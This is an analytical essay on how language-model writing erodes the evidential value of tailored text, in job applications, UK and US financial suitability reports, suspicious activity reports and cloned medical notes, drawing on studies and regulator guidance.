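A before-and-after comparison can pick up other changes in the market. The platform offered its tool only to members on its more expensive plans, so Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, compared how much those members' letters changed with how much everyone else's changed over the same months. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affected both groups equally. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool arrived, so the method also assumes that GPT-4's effect had settled by then.

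Cui and colleagues measured tailoring more simply, by how much the distinctive words in a letter overlap with those in the job post. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations. Access to the tool helped people less if their earlier letters were already well tailored, so it narrowed the gap between strong and weak writers. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by about 5%, but that result did not hold in their robustness checks.

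The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after the launch (Cui and colleagues reported 51% in an earlier version). This figure compares all applications before and after the launch, rather than members with each other, so it is weaker evidence that the tool caused the drop. A month-by-month analysis that accounts separately for GPT-4 also shows a decline, starting in the first month.

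The link weakened by 70% among letters written with the tool, which made up only about 17% of the total, and by 36% among the rest. The 36% drop is the loss Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour expected for careful writers once readers know that a machine could have produced the text. However, some of those other letters may have been written with ChatGPT rather than by hand.

Employers relied more on work history. The link between callbacks and a freelancer's reputation score grew by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that employers filled or freelancers completed. They suggest that work histories partly made up for the lost information. But different people could have gotten the jobs without changing these figures, and Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

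Over three quarters of the letters written with the tool went out within a minute of the click. When a freelancer spent about three minutes longer than usual on the draft, their chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, which is large compared with the average of 0.44%. People may edit more when a job suits them, so this doesn't show that editing caused the offers. But Galdin and Silbert found that extra time lowered the tailoring score of such proposals, so employers seem to respond to something that accompanies extra editing time and that measures of tailoring don't capture.

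### Who gains, and whether readers notice

In an experiment reported in *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues asked 137 students at two Dutch universities to write cover letters for entry-level jobs at four large companies, and gave a randomly chosen group access to ChatGPT. Recruiters from the companies marked the letters without knowing who had used it. ChatGPT raised the average mark by a little over 0.2 standard deviations and helped weaker applicants more, so the marks separated strong applicants from weak ones less clearly.

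Using ChatGPT didn't raise the chance of an interview. Recruiters cared most about clarity and the applicant's motivation. ChatGPT removed grammatical mistakes but used longer words, so clarity hardly changed. It improved introductions and conclusions, but not the passages on motivation, although students repeatedly asked it to. This is only weak evidence that the personal parts of a document stay informative, because the students were using GPT-3.5 in spring 2024 and had an hour to express their own motives. A newer model with a client's full interview notes has much more information to draw on.

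The market data mostly record how employers reacted to letters. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites experiments by Bo Cowgill and colleagues on hiring and start-up investing, which measured more directly whether readers chose well. When applicants had access to ChatGPT, screening accuracy fell by 4 to 9%. This modest loss suggests that readers in those experiments could still learn a good deal from what they read.

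Readers can only adjust for machine writing if they consider that a machine may have been used. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, showed 647 Americans a ChatGPT-written message, such as a cover letter or a thank-you note, from someone called Alex. People who were told that AI had written the message thought much less of Alex than people who were told that Alex had written every word. A third group was told nothing about AI and judged Alex as favourably as the group told that Alex was the writer. A fourth group was told that the message might or might not be AI-generated, and marked Alex down only slightly, as if there were a 19% chance that AI had written it. Yet 46% of the participants had used such tools to write to other people in the previous two weeks.

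Employers on Freelancer.com were much more sceptical, perhaps partly because they were spending their own money and could compare dozens of letters for the same job, whereas Zhu and Molnar's participants read one imaginary message. Experience seems to matter too. Cui and colleagues found that the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51% among employers who had hired on the platform before, and by 29% among the others. An examiner who reads files for a living is probably closer to the experienced employers, while a client who receives one suitability report in their life is closer to Zhu and Molnar's participants.

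However, scepticism doesn't help a reader tell the texts apart. In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues had 401 recruiters assess some of the students' letters, and the recruiters did no better than chance at telling which writers had used ChatGPT. When recruiters knew who had used it, they rated the best unaided letters more highly and were more likely to invite those applicants to the next stage.

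### Was the signal partly a reward for writing well?

People who write well have always had an advantage over people who know just as much but write badly. If much of what readers of job applications rewarded was writing skill, machine-generated text removes that bias as well as the signal that tailored writing gave about applicants.

The best evidence for this comes from a 2021 experiment in which Emma Wiles and colleagues gave some job-seekers on an online platform, most of them non-native English speakers, a tool that suggested corrections to their résumés. As Cui and colleagues summarise it, the tool improved the job-seekers' employment outcomes, and employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired. The corrections seem to have helped employers see what applicants could do. If good grammar had been a reliable sign of ability, employers should have been disappointed by people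 whose grammar came from software.

Tailoring on Freelancer.com doesn't look like the same kind of advantage. Employers there paid for engagement with the job, not general polish. The same person's proposals were also more tailored when they spent longer on them, and writing skill doesn't change much from one application to the next. But Galdin and Silbert's simulated hiring figures may be more vulnerable to the objection. Their model estimates ability from the prices people ask and the effort they put into applying, so a good programmer who dislikes writing and submits short proposals could count as less able than they are.

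For compliance, the important distinction is probably between correcting an adviser's reasons and supplying them. An adviser who uses software to tidy up interview notes must still have interviewed the client. In Stephenson's terms, the ignorance tax survives, and the examiner gets a clearer view of what the adviser knew. But an adviser who asks the software for the reasons doesn't need any notes. Because the same model can do both and the finished reports may look the same, an examiner can't easily give credit for corrected reasons without also giving it for supplied ones.

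### How far the comparison carries over

More than 99.9% of the applications in Galdin and Silbert's data came from freelancers who had never worked for that employer. An advice firm, by contrast, deals with the same regulator for years and has a reputation to lose. A professor writing for Knowledge at Wharton argues that letters of recommendation will stay informative even when AI helps to write them, because a referee who vouches for a weak candidate loses credibility. The same could hold for a compliance officer who signs off hundreds of files. But a referee's reputation suffers only if the reader finds out that the candidate was weak. An employer on Freelancer.com usually learns within days whether the work was good, whereas complaints about pension transfers tend to arrive years later. A firm also learns from repeated dealings which explanations examiners accept, and it can use a language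 model to reproduce them at will.

A regulator that deals with the same firms repeatedly can at least judge them by their records, as employers did with reputation scores. In the theoretical model of *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026), this becomes the best policy as applicants differ more in how easily they can inflate what they write. In the limit, an employer who also cares about the burden of applying should hire on credentials and work history alone. This result assumes that, among people with similar records, skill at inflating an application is unrelated to ability. Relying on records also disadvantages newcomers, so Qian and Yu would let some applicants with weaker records qualify through a demanding written report. A new advice firm with no history would need something similar.

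A second difference is the penalty for false statements. A freelancer who exaggerates risks a bad rating, but an adviser who invents a client's wishes may be fined or lose their career. This should deter advisers from inventing facts more than bad ratings deter freelancers. It does less to deter an adviser from writing a report that states only true facts but selects them to favour a product already picked, which is the kind of tailoring that has become easy.

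The analogy with hiring is probably weakest here, because examiners can also demand the records behind a rationale. Galdin and Silbert could see that time spent on an application still predicted good work after ChatGPT because they had the platform's logs. Employers didn't have the logs, so they lost this information even though it still existed, and they have to create new evidence. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests paying someone to do the first tenth of a job before committing to the rest. An examiner who can obtain a call recording is more like the researchers than the employers. But checking records takes time, so examiners have this advantage only for the files they choose to check.

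Employers and examiners also make different kinds of decisions. An employer choosing one person from dozens can discount every letter and still fill the job. An examiner usually has to pass or fail each file separately, and doubting every well-written report gives them no grounds for failing any particular one. An examiner may therefore become as sceptical as an employer and still approve the same files.

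Most compliance files never reach an examiner, and many proposals on Freelancer.com also go unread. Employers considered about 12 applications per job before ChatGPT and 17 afterwards, while the average number they received rose from 29 to 63. But each job had an employer looking for somebody to hire, which gave freelancers a reason to write careful proposals. An adviser whose report will probably stay in a file unless the client complains has less reason to take care, and this was true even when writing a report took an afternoon. If many advisers were already pasting in stock reasons, their reports carried less information than a good freelance proposal did, so assuming a loss of information as large as the one in hiring would overstate the effect of language models.

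## Regulators' complaints about boilerplate in financial records

The UK's financial regulator complained about advisers' use of stock reasons years before ChatGPT. In the mid-2010s Rory Percival, then a technical specialist at the FCA, told an industry conference that firms should avoid suitability reports with the client's objectives already filled in. Miller reported in *FCA's Percival* that Percival wanted the adviser to write a personal report based on the client. "I see a lot of standardisation and repetition," Percival said.

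Regulators call wording boilerplate when a firm reuses it across files regardless of the facts of each case. An example is the template objective "You want your money to grow over the medium to long term." This is true of many clients, but it goes into the report whether or not the adviser has asked, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it is almost no evidence that the adviser did ask.

Percival also said that changing was in firms' own interest, because a firm that showed why its recommendation suited the individual client would have a better defence against the FCA, complaints and the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides disputes that customers and firms can't settle themselves. That promise was reasonable while only someone who knew the client could write specific text.

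Complaints about boilerplate in financial records cover at least four faults. The text may not fit the client, or it may show no comparison with other options. The firm may have written it to protect itself. It may also be too long for anyone to use. A language model that tailors the text to each case affects each of these faults differently.

### Text that does not fit the client

Mrs Khan and Mr Doyle are invented clients of the same firm. Mrs Khan is 61, manages a shop and hopes to retire at 65. She has inherited £20,000 and owes £18,000 on her mortgage. Mr Doyle is 33, rents a flat and has saved £20,000 towards a house he wants to buy in two years. An adviser talks to each of them for ten minutes, fills in a form and recommends the same medium-risk fund of shares and bonds.

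In 2015, both reports might have contained the sentence "You want your money to work harder over the medium to long term, and you are comfortable with moderate risk." An examiner who opened both files would notice the repetition and wonder whether the adviser had thought about either client. Looking more closely, the examiner would find that Mr Doyle needs his money in two years and could lose the house if the market has fallen by then.

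Now suppose the adviser gives both forms to a language model and prompts it to explain why the fund is suitable. The reason given in Mrs Khan's report is that her inheritance needs to keep ahead of rising prices through a retirement that could last 25 years. The reason in Mr Doyle's is that he is building a deposit while paying rent, and moderate growth would help his savings keep up with house prices. The two reports share no sentences, and every personal detail is correct. But nobody has asked whether Mrs Khan should pay off her mortgage first, or whether Mr Doyle should keep his deposit in a savings account.

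An examiner can still find the problem in Mr Doyle's file, because the form records when he wants to buy, but repeated wording no longer points to it. Anyone can spot repeated wording without knowing about investments, and simple software can search thousands of files for it. Galdin and Silbert used the same clue when they gave no job-specific marks to proposals that nearly duplicated another by the same freelancer. Without that clue, somebody has to read the whole file and understand the product to see that a two-year goal conflicts with a fund of shares.

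A hypothetical example shows how useful stock wording might have been as a sign of a missing assessment. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 files, and advisers made a real individual assessment in 900 of them. Stock wording appears in 80% of the 100 files without a real assessment. It also appears in 20% of the other 900, because some advisers assess clients carefully and then paste in a sentence to save time.

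| Invented figures | Files | Files with no individual assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Stock wording | 260 | 80 (31%) |
| Original wording | 740 | 20 (3%) |
| All files, once a model rewords every report | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |

Stock wording is weak evidence against any single file, since 180 of the 260 files that contain it record a proper assessment. But an examiner who reads only those 260 finds 80 of the 100 files where the adviser skipped the assessment. The chance of a skipped assessment is about 3% in files with original wording, compared with 10% across all files. Once a model rewords every file, the examiner can no longer use the wording to decide which files to read or which to trust more, even though the advisers have behaved exactly as before.

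Firms could always have paid someone to disguise boilerplate by rewording each report by hand. This was rarely worthwhile, because the same money could have paid for the adviser to spend longer with the client.

The loss matters less to an examiner who doesn't rely on wording. The FCA's *Instructions for Investment Advice Assessment Tool (IAAT)* describe how its file assessors work. The instructions cover most investment advice given since January 2018, but not retirement income advice or defined benefit transfers. The FCA warns firms not to treat them as guidance on how to comply.

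The assessor completes a spreadsheet for each piece of advice, starting with the client information on file and then moving to suitability. If the firm did not collect enough information to make a recommendation, and the assessor can't judge suitability without it, the rating is "Not compliant – halt assessment". The assessor stops there even if the advice seems unlikely to have done harm, though they can note that in a separate box. If there is enough information, the assessor then judges whether the recommendation was suitable. The spreadsheet generates suggested ratings, which the assessor must confirm based on what a reasonably competent firm should have known at the time.

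This order gives some protection against a fluent rationale, because the rationale can't make up for an empty file unless somebody also invents the facts. But Mr Doyle's form records his age, savings and plans, so his file might well pass the information test. The result then depends on the suitability judgment, where the assessor reads the report's explanation of why those facts support the fund. The assessor completes a separate spreadsheet for each piece of advice, so the procedure doesn't require them to compare Mr Doyle's report with Mrs Khan's. Assessors probably noticed repeated wording because they had read many files from the same firm.

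Assessors also write rationales, and the FCA tells them to record enough detail for a colleague to form a view without opening the client's file. If an assessor used a language model to write those rationales, the colleague checking them would have the same difficulty as an examiner reading an adviser's report.

### No sign of a comparison

A rationale can fit the client without giving a reason to choose one product over another. Everything in Mrs Khan's report would support choosing any of several hundred similar funds, and much of it would also support paying off her mortgage instead of investing.

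US brokers mostly don't have to write down their reasons for recommendations, so SEC examiners have had fewer reports to criticise and have looked more at firms' procedures. In January 2023 the SEC's Division of Examinations published a risk alert on findings from early examinations under Regulation Best Interest. Some firms told their brokers to consider reasonably available alternatives but didn't explain how. Some told brokers to document the basis for certain recommendations but didn't say when to do so or what to include. Others had built systems for comparing costs and alternatives, but didn't require brokers to use them or couldn't tell whether they had.

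The last of these comes closest to the problem with language models. Owning a comparison tool, or having comparisons in its reports, doesn't prove that anyone at a firm compared anything. After an adviser has chosen Mr Doyle's fund, a model can list three alternatives and give a plausible reason for rejecting each in a few seconds. SEC staff warned against making the comparison retroactively, but the text of a comparison doesn't show when somebody made it. A log showing that the broker opened the comparison tool a week before the recommendation would be better evidence than a page of well-argued alternatives.

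Consultants who review British files describe a related gap. Forvis Mazars' *Getting suitability right*, which draws on the firm's work with advice businesses, finds that advisers have often gathered the relevant information but haven't explained how it led to the recommendation. For example, a file may go straight from a client's score on a risk questionnaire to an investment strategy. The advice firm should also show how it weighed that score against the client's goals and ability to bear losses, especially if these conflict. According to Forvis Mazars, internal checks that focus on whether mandatory fields are complete are unlikely to catch a missing explanation.

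This is the experience of a firm that sells compliance services, reported without file counts, so it doesn't show how common the gap is. But the gap is in the part of a report that a language model supplies most readily. Given a risk score, a goal and a fund, a model will write the sentence that connects them. An examiner then can't tell whether the adviser made the connection and forgot to write it down, or never made it.

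The UK may soon require less evidence that firms compared alternative products. The FCA's *CP26/10* (2026), a consultation opened in March, proposed to merge and simplify two sets of suitability rules. According to *Reforming the advice landscape* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, the proposals would remove detailed rules on assessing alternative products. The FCA would rely instead on the Consumer Duty, its general requirement that firms deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Some customers could lose the right to sue when a firm breaks a rule, although they could still complain to the firm or the ombudsman.

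Removing a duty to assess alternatives does less harm if firms could already satisfy it with text. The duty is useful mainly because it makes an adviser look at them. If the adviser can choose a product and then have a model write the comparison, the comparison no longer shows that the adviser looked at the alternatives. The same is true of a comparison that a firm writes to show it has met the Consumer Duty.

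### Reports that protect the firm

Firms also write reports to defend themselves. Freshfields say the FCA accepts that firms often collect more information than they need, largely to reduce the risk of a later regulatory challenge. Freshfields call the result defensive compliance, with long reports and advice that many people can't afford. Cooper (2026), in *Time for suitability reports to grow up*, describes the same thing from the point of view of paraplanners, who research and draft reports for advisers. He blames fear of scrutiny, complaints and file checks for reports that protect the firm without necessarily helping the client.

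A defensive report may be true. An adviser may give excellent advice and then add six pages of warnings in case the market falls. But an adviser who gave poor advice would include the same warnings, and possibly more, so an examiner can learn almost nothing about the decision from them.

Language models make this fault worse because they make defensive writing easier without removing the reason for it. An adviser who once stopped at six pages of warnings because somebody had to write them can now generate a tailored answer to every objection an ombudsman might raise. Percival's advice adds to the incentive, because if individual detail is a firm's best defence, a firm that cares mainly about defending itself will produce as much as it can.

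Banks have the same incentive when they report suspected crime. In the US, a bank that suspects money laundering must send the authorities a suspicious activity report, which includes a written narrative. A bank that misses a case can face a large penalty, while an unnecessary report takes little beyond staff time. In 2005 William Fox, then director of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects these reports, warned that banks were filing defensively and that the extra reports made the whole collection less valuable. FinCEN had already published guidance in 2003 saying that a complete narrative should cover who was involved, what they did, when, where, why it was suspicious and how it worked. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, found similar problems with British reports in 2019. It recommended a standard form and clearer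 guidance on what counts as suspicion.

Authorities have complained both that banks send too many reports and that the narratives are too thin. A language model can help a lot with thin narratives, because much of what an investigator needs, such as names, dates, amounts and the route the money took, is already in the bank's records, and the model can put it in order. The investigator can check these facts, and they are useful whoever wrote them down. But the model also makes filing easier, so a bank that reports defensively will probably report more. A thin narrative used to suggest that the bank had little to go on, and an investigator could reasonably give it low priority. When every report is well written, the investigator needs another way to find the cases where someone at the bank was worried.

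A bank's suspicious activity report mostly starts an inquiry by somebody else, while an adviser's report justifies a decision that already affects the client. The facts in a suspicious activity report can therefore be valuable even if the stated suspicion was a formality. In October 2025, FinCEN and the US banking regulators confirmed that banks don't have to document a decision *not* to file one. That removes some defensive writing by removing the expectation that banks will explain these decisions, which better drafting tools cannot do.

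### Reports that are too long to use

The FCA's CP26/10 describes suitability reports as too long, too repetitive and too focused on compliance, according to Cooper, who works for LIBF, a financial education body. He highlights its statement that firms must not use suitability reports as compliance records. Reports should explain the recommendation and its disadvantages to the client, while detailed evidence, assessments and research notes stay in the file. Cooper says the FCA decided not to publish a model report because it didn't want to create a new box-ticking exercise.

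The final rules of December 2026 keep this approach. The FCA and Financial Ombudsman Service's *Joint Statement on Limited Scope and Ongoing Advice* confirms that the rules support concise reports. Firms can link to warnings they have already given clients clearly instead of repeating them. When a client complains, the ombudsman will read the report alongside the other information the client received, and won't judge whether the firm met its obligations by the report's length alone.

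A client who stops reading a 40-page report on page 5 learns little about the risks described on page 30. Long reports also make advice expensive. LBC's *Customers ‘to get more support to make informed decisions about their money’* repeats an FCA estimate that in 2024, seven million adults had at least £10,000 to invest, held all of it in cash and received no regulated advice.

A language model can shorten an overlong report if asked, for example by cutting 40 pages to three and leaving the rest in the file. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* describes a similar use in FCA examples of good and poor practice from October 2026, in which one firm used AI to refine its replies to complaints. The firm tested the new wording on a sample of consumers before using it, and they found it clearer. Other firms had assumed their AI text was clear without testing it on different groups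 of consumers.

However, a shorter report gives less information to an examiner who relies on it alone. Stephenson's theory suggests that when text is easy to produce, a reader can respond by demanding more of it, so long as quality can keep rising. The FCA is moving in the opposite direction, for the client's sake. If three pages are enough, a careful adviser can't stand out by writing thirty, and the examiner has to look for evidence of that care elsewhere in the file.

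The change also reverses the FCA's pension transfer guidance, which praised self-contained reports as good practice. Cooper's account of CP26/10 suggests that, for most advice, the FCA no longer wants the report to serve as the evidence. Pension transfers are a partial exception because, as Freshfields note, the extra information requirements for giving up guaranteed benefits would stay.

Shorter reports won't necessarily mean fewer written reasons. CP26/10 proposed that firms collect "sufficient" information about a client, instead of the "necessary" information the old rule required, and replace annual reviews of ongoing clients with periodic reviews based on their needs. Both changes would give firms more discretion, and examiners will want to know how firms used it. The FCA and Financial Ombudsman Service say the ombudsman will consider how a firm has shown that it took an ongoing client's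 needs, characteristics and objectives into account when deciding how often to review their investments.

A firm that reviews Mrs Khan's investments every three years may therefore want to explain why three years suits her. A model can write a sentence justifying that interval, but it could justify five years just as well. The sentence is more informative if the firm wrote it before she complained, and even more so if the firm's other clients have different intervals that match their circumstances.

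In *Simpler advice rules should not mean simpler client understanding*, Dowding and Coates worry that firms will start to treat some of the work of getting to know a client as optional. This would be harder to notice if the reports still read as though the adviser knew the client well.

The new rules also leave firms with a reason to write defensively. Rachel Vahey, quoted by Investment International, says advisers who offer a pared-back service "will still be on the hook if something goes wrong". Steven Levin, chief executive of the wealth manager Quilter, told the same outlet that firms need confidence that examiners who review proportionate advice years later will still consider it proportionate. The FCA plans to publish case studies to help. Until firms trust them, many will probably give the client three pages and file thirty defensive ones that a model can produce for almost nothing.

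### When the client data are real

Regulators asked firms for reports that dealt with the individual client, not for effort in writing them, and software that produces such reports from accurate records meets that request. On this view, machine-generated rationales are a remedy for boilerplate, even if examiners can no longer use boilerplate to identify careless work.

The invented figures above give this argument some support. Stock wording cast suspicion on 180 files in which the adviser had done the work properly. If a model writes those reports from the adviser's notes, clients get explanations that mention their own circumstances, and the examiner stops wasting time on good files. But the reports in the other 80 files would look just as tailored, even though the work was not done properly. Whether the benefit outweighs this harm depends partly on the ratio of good files to bad ones among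 those with boilerplate, which nobody seems to have measured. If nearly all boilerplate came from careful advisers who hated paperwork, repeated wording was never much evidence of poor work, and better drafting is mostly a benefit.

Forvis Mazars observes that advisers gather information and then fail to connect it to the recommendation, which could support either side. A model can restore a connection that the adviser made but left out, and the adviser can confirm that it is right. But if the adviser never made the connection, the model creates a reason that nobody had. Forvis Mazars suggests that files need to improve both in substance and in how firms document it, so both cases presumably occur.

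How the firm uses the model matters too. Mr Doyle's adviser asked the model to explain why the fund was suitable. Before choosing a product, the adviser could have given it the same form and asked which facts about the client would make a fund of shares and bonds a bad idea. A competent model would very likely have pointed out that Mr Doyle needs the money in two years, and the adviser might then have recommended a savings account. Used this way, the model helps with the assessment itself, which benefits Mr Doyle's finances as well as his file.

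But the two uses can produce identical reports for a client like Mrs Khan, whose fund may be a sensible choice. One adviser tested the recommendation against her mortgage and retirement date before making it, while the other made it first and then asked for a justification. Both reports are accurate because they use real client data, but an examiner can't tell from that data which adviser wrote which report, and an accurate report can leave out the mortgage entirely.

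A report that contains only true facts about the client still has value, because a reader can test the recommendation against those facts, as the FCA did with the pension client who wanted "flexibility" and a guaranteed income. A reader can't do this with a template that contains only "medium to long term". Mr Doyle's machine-written report may therefore be more useful than his 2015 one to an examiner who reads closely, particularly if it mentions the two years. It is worse for an examiner who skims, because it reads as if an adviser had considered Mr Doyle's case carefully.

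### How far the complaints anticipated the problem

Regulators understood years ago that a report can contain everything the rules require without explaining anything about the decision, and that firms write with the examiner in mind. Both observations apply quite well to machine-generated rationales.

The regulators proposed the wrong remedy. Percival told firms to replace standard objectives with individual ones because, in his experience, advisers who wrote about a client's own objectives had thought about that client. In the mid-2010s, people had little reason to doubt that. His complaint was about missing assessments, but the evidence he saw was repeated wording, so he asked firms to change the wording. A firm that follows his advice with a language model can now remove the repeated wording without doing the assessment.

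The FCA's methods have held up better than its advice on drafting. Its assessors look for client information before they consider suitability, and under its pension guidance they compare the reason a firm gives with everything else the client told it. Neither method depends on the report being hard to write. CP26/10 separates the report from the evidence, which also encourages examiners to look beyond the report's wording, although the FCA's aim was to make reports readable. This only helps if the evidence is harder to generate than the report. A recording of Mr Doyle's ten-minute meeting would show an examiner how little the adviser asked, but a typed note might not, since a model can write that too.

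The FCA's October 2026 examples on AI apply existing rules and propose no new ones. National Law Review reports that firms remain responsible for what happens to consumers, that the FCA wants human oversight to be more than box-ticking, and that some firms had gaps in documentation because they lacked a structured way to test and approve AI tools. These are sensible requirements for controlling a drafting tool, but a firm that checks its machine-written reports for accuracy and clarity would have approved Mr Doyle's, which was both. A reviewer would have stopped it only by asking why someone buying a house in two years was putting the deposit into shares.

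## Copied notes and stock reasons in medical records

Years before language models, American doctors could produce a long, detailed record in seconds by copying an old one. From 2011 the US government paid hospitals and doctors that used electronic records, and the software let a clinician copy the last visit's note into today's and change a few lines.

Mr Grant, a hypothetical 68-year-old patient, sees his doctor every three months about high blood pressure, high cholesterol and a sore knee. In January the doctor examines his heart, lungs and knee and writes up the findings. In April they talk for five minutes, and the doctor copies the January note and changes the date. The April note therefore describes a heart and lung examination that never took place. It also contains the sentence "Continue current treatment, benefits outweigh risks", which is true but would be equally true of most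 other patients.

The examination is a false fact, while the sentence about benefits and risks is a generic reason, true but uninformative. An examiner can recognise a generic reason by reading it, but usually needs evidence from outside the note to expose a false fact, which looks like the kind of detail the examiner hopes to find. A language model can turn almost any generic reason into a specific one. Whether it adds or removes false facts depends on the information it has.

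### Why payers came to doubt copied notes

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans, pays for a service only if it was medically necessary, which roughly means that the patient's condition called for it. The doctor submits a claim with a billing code, and Medicare pays more for codes that describe more complex visits. A reviewer may ask for the visit note to check that the doctor did the work the code describes and that the patient needed it.

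CGS Administrators, one of the private contractors that process these claims, warned doctors about "cloned" notes in *Electronic Medical Record Tips* (2012). It defined cloning as documentation that is "exactly the same from beneficiary to beneficiary". It reasoned that patients would not all have the same problem and symptoms and need the same treatment, so cloned notes lacked the individual information needed to show medical necessity. CGS would refuse to pay for the services and would recover money it had already paid. It also told doctors that the volume of documentation shouldn't be the main influence on the level of service they billed.

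This policy treats a generic reason almost as severely as a false fact. The contractor called cloning a misrepresentation of medical necessity, even though every word of a cloned note might be true. A nurse who gives 40 flu vaccinations in a morning can honestly write the same note 40 times. The contractor's suspicion is more reasonable for a longer visit, because two patients rarely describe their symptoms the same way.

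Twelve years later, another contractor, Palmetto GBA, published much the same warning in *Medical Record Cloning* (2024), repeating several sentences almost word for word. The repetition is harmless because the rule hadn't changed, and doctors who copy a patient's surgical history from note to note can likewise argue that the history hasn't changed. Palmetto added that each note must show what was different about that visit, and that changing the date isn't enough.

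Both contractors define cloned notes by their similarity to other notes. Suppose Mr Grant's doctor asks a language model to rewrite the January note for April. The April note will still describe an examination that didn't happen, but it won't meet either definition because it will share few sentences with the January note or with any other patient's notes.

Templates raise a similar problem. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) allows them but discourages templates that offer only check boxes, predefined answers or a small space for text, because these often fail to capture enough detail. This advice resembles the FCA's request for individual wording in suitability reports, and a language model can satisfy both.

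### What auditors could detect

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees Medicare, investigated copying soon after hospitals adopted electronic health records (EHRs). *Not All Recommended Fraud Safeguards Have Been Implemented in Hospital EHR Technology* (2013) reports a survey of 864 hospitals, 95% of which replied. Only 24% had a policy on copying and pasting, and most of those policies simply made the clinician responsible for checking that copied text was accurate.

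The inspectors distinguished copying from overdocumentation, the practice of adding false or irrelevant material so that a visit appears to justify a higher payment. Some record systems made this easy because ticking one box could generate a long passage. If Mr Grant's doctor ticked "heart normal" and the software generated a description of a full cardiac examination, the note would describe more work than the doctor had done.

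A companion report, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CMS and Its Contractors Have Adopted Few Program Integrity Practices* (2014), covered the Medicare contractors who review these notes. Of 18 contractors, 15 said they could identify overdocumentation in electronic records, but only 9 said they could identify copied text. The inspectors explained that a reviewer can see overdocumentation in the record for a single claim but may have to compare several claims to notice copying. All six contractors that specialised in fraud said they could spot copied language in paper records, but only three said they could in electronic ones. The inspectors didn't verify these self-assessments.

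Reviewers of paper records could look for clues such as changes in handwriting, which electronic records lack. Audit logs, which record who changed a note and when, offered a replacement. One contractor used them to check that a doctor hadn't altered a record after the visit. But only 3 of the 18 contractors used audit logs at all, and many logs didn't record how text entered a note. In the earlier HHS Office of Inspector General survey, 44% of hospitals had logs that recorded this, for example whether text was typed or pasted. The same share of hospitals could delete their logs. At the eight hospitals the inspectors visited, staff used the logs to catch people snooping on patients, such as celebrities or relatives, but never to look for fraud.

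So even before anyone used a language model to write notes, reviewers had become less able to judge a note by how it read. Better evidence was available, but few reviewers asked for it.

### How much of the record is copied

Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, measured copying in all 104 million notes that staff at one Pennsylvania health system wrote about adult patients between 2015 and 2020. They counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of the text was duplicated. Slightly more than half of the duplicated text repeated the same clinician's earlier writing, and the rest repeated a colleague's.

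This figure differs from a count of cloned notes as the contractors define them. The method matches text only within one patient's record, so it would miss a doctor who pasted the same paragraph into 30 different charts, and it also misses paraphrases. Much of what it does catch is legitimate. If Mr Grant had his appendix removed in 1998, every later note can repeat the fact without misleading anybody.

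Steinkamp and colleagues conclude that duplication is a rational response to a badly designed system, which requires a new document for every visit and gives clinicians no shared page to update. This seems right for most duplication, since doctors, nurses and therapists all copied text. But harmless copying makes harmful copying harder to find. A physician with ten patients in a day would have to read about 85 pages to cover their records, and half of that text would be repeated. An error in one note can spread to dozens, and a reader may take the repetition for confirmation.

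Steinkamp and colleagues report that the duplicated share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Some of that rise may come from the method, because their data begin in January 2015 and the earliest notes had little earlier text to match. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by comparing each note only with the same author's previous one. At an Oregon medical centre, the repeated share of the median note rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018, while its length grew from 401 words to 642. In 2018, clinicians typed 29.4% of the text and copied 14.7%, and the other 55.9% came from templates.

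Notes for visits billed at level 4 of Medicare's five levels were also about 28% longer than notes for level 3 visits. This shows why a payer might have taken length as a sign of work done, and why the contractor warned against relying on volume. Doctors weren't necessarily padding notes to justify higher bills, though, because more complex visits need more explanation. CMS reduced its documentation requirements for outpatient visits in 2019 and again in 2021, partly in response to complaints about long notes.

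### Examinations that nobody saw

Counting duplicated text doesn't show whether the text is true. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared nine trainee emergency doctors' notes on 180 patient visits with what observers who followed the doctors saw or heard. The observations confirmed only 53.2% of the body systems that the notes recorded as examined, and 38.5% of those recorded in the review of systems, in which a doctor asks about symptoms in each part of the body.

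An unconfirmed item may still be genuine, since an observer can miss a quick look at someone's skin, and a doctor may have learned about a symptom from an earlier chart. Berdahl and colleagues claim only that some notes may not reflect what doctors did, and their sample of nine trainees is small. Still, the gap between the notes and the observations is too wide to assume that detailed human notes are accurate. Templates are one likely cause. Rule and colleagues point out that a template can insert normal findings by default, leaving the clinician to delete whatever they didn't check.

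Researchers have also sent actors to clinics with rehearsed complaints, without telling the doctors which patients were actors. In *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, the odds that a note contained something that hadn't happened were 26% lower after clinicians received feedback from such visits than before. The researchers also looked for things clinicians did but left out of their notes. Both errors matter in judging machine-written notes.

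### Reasons for overriding an alert

Clinicians also have to give reasons while they work. Mr Grant takes simvastatin for his cholesterol, and his doctor now prescribes amlodipine for his blood pressure. The prescribing software warns that the combination can damage muscle. To continue, the doctor must choose a reason, such as "Will monitor as recommended", from a short menu. Here, monitoring could mean a blood test for creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle.

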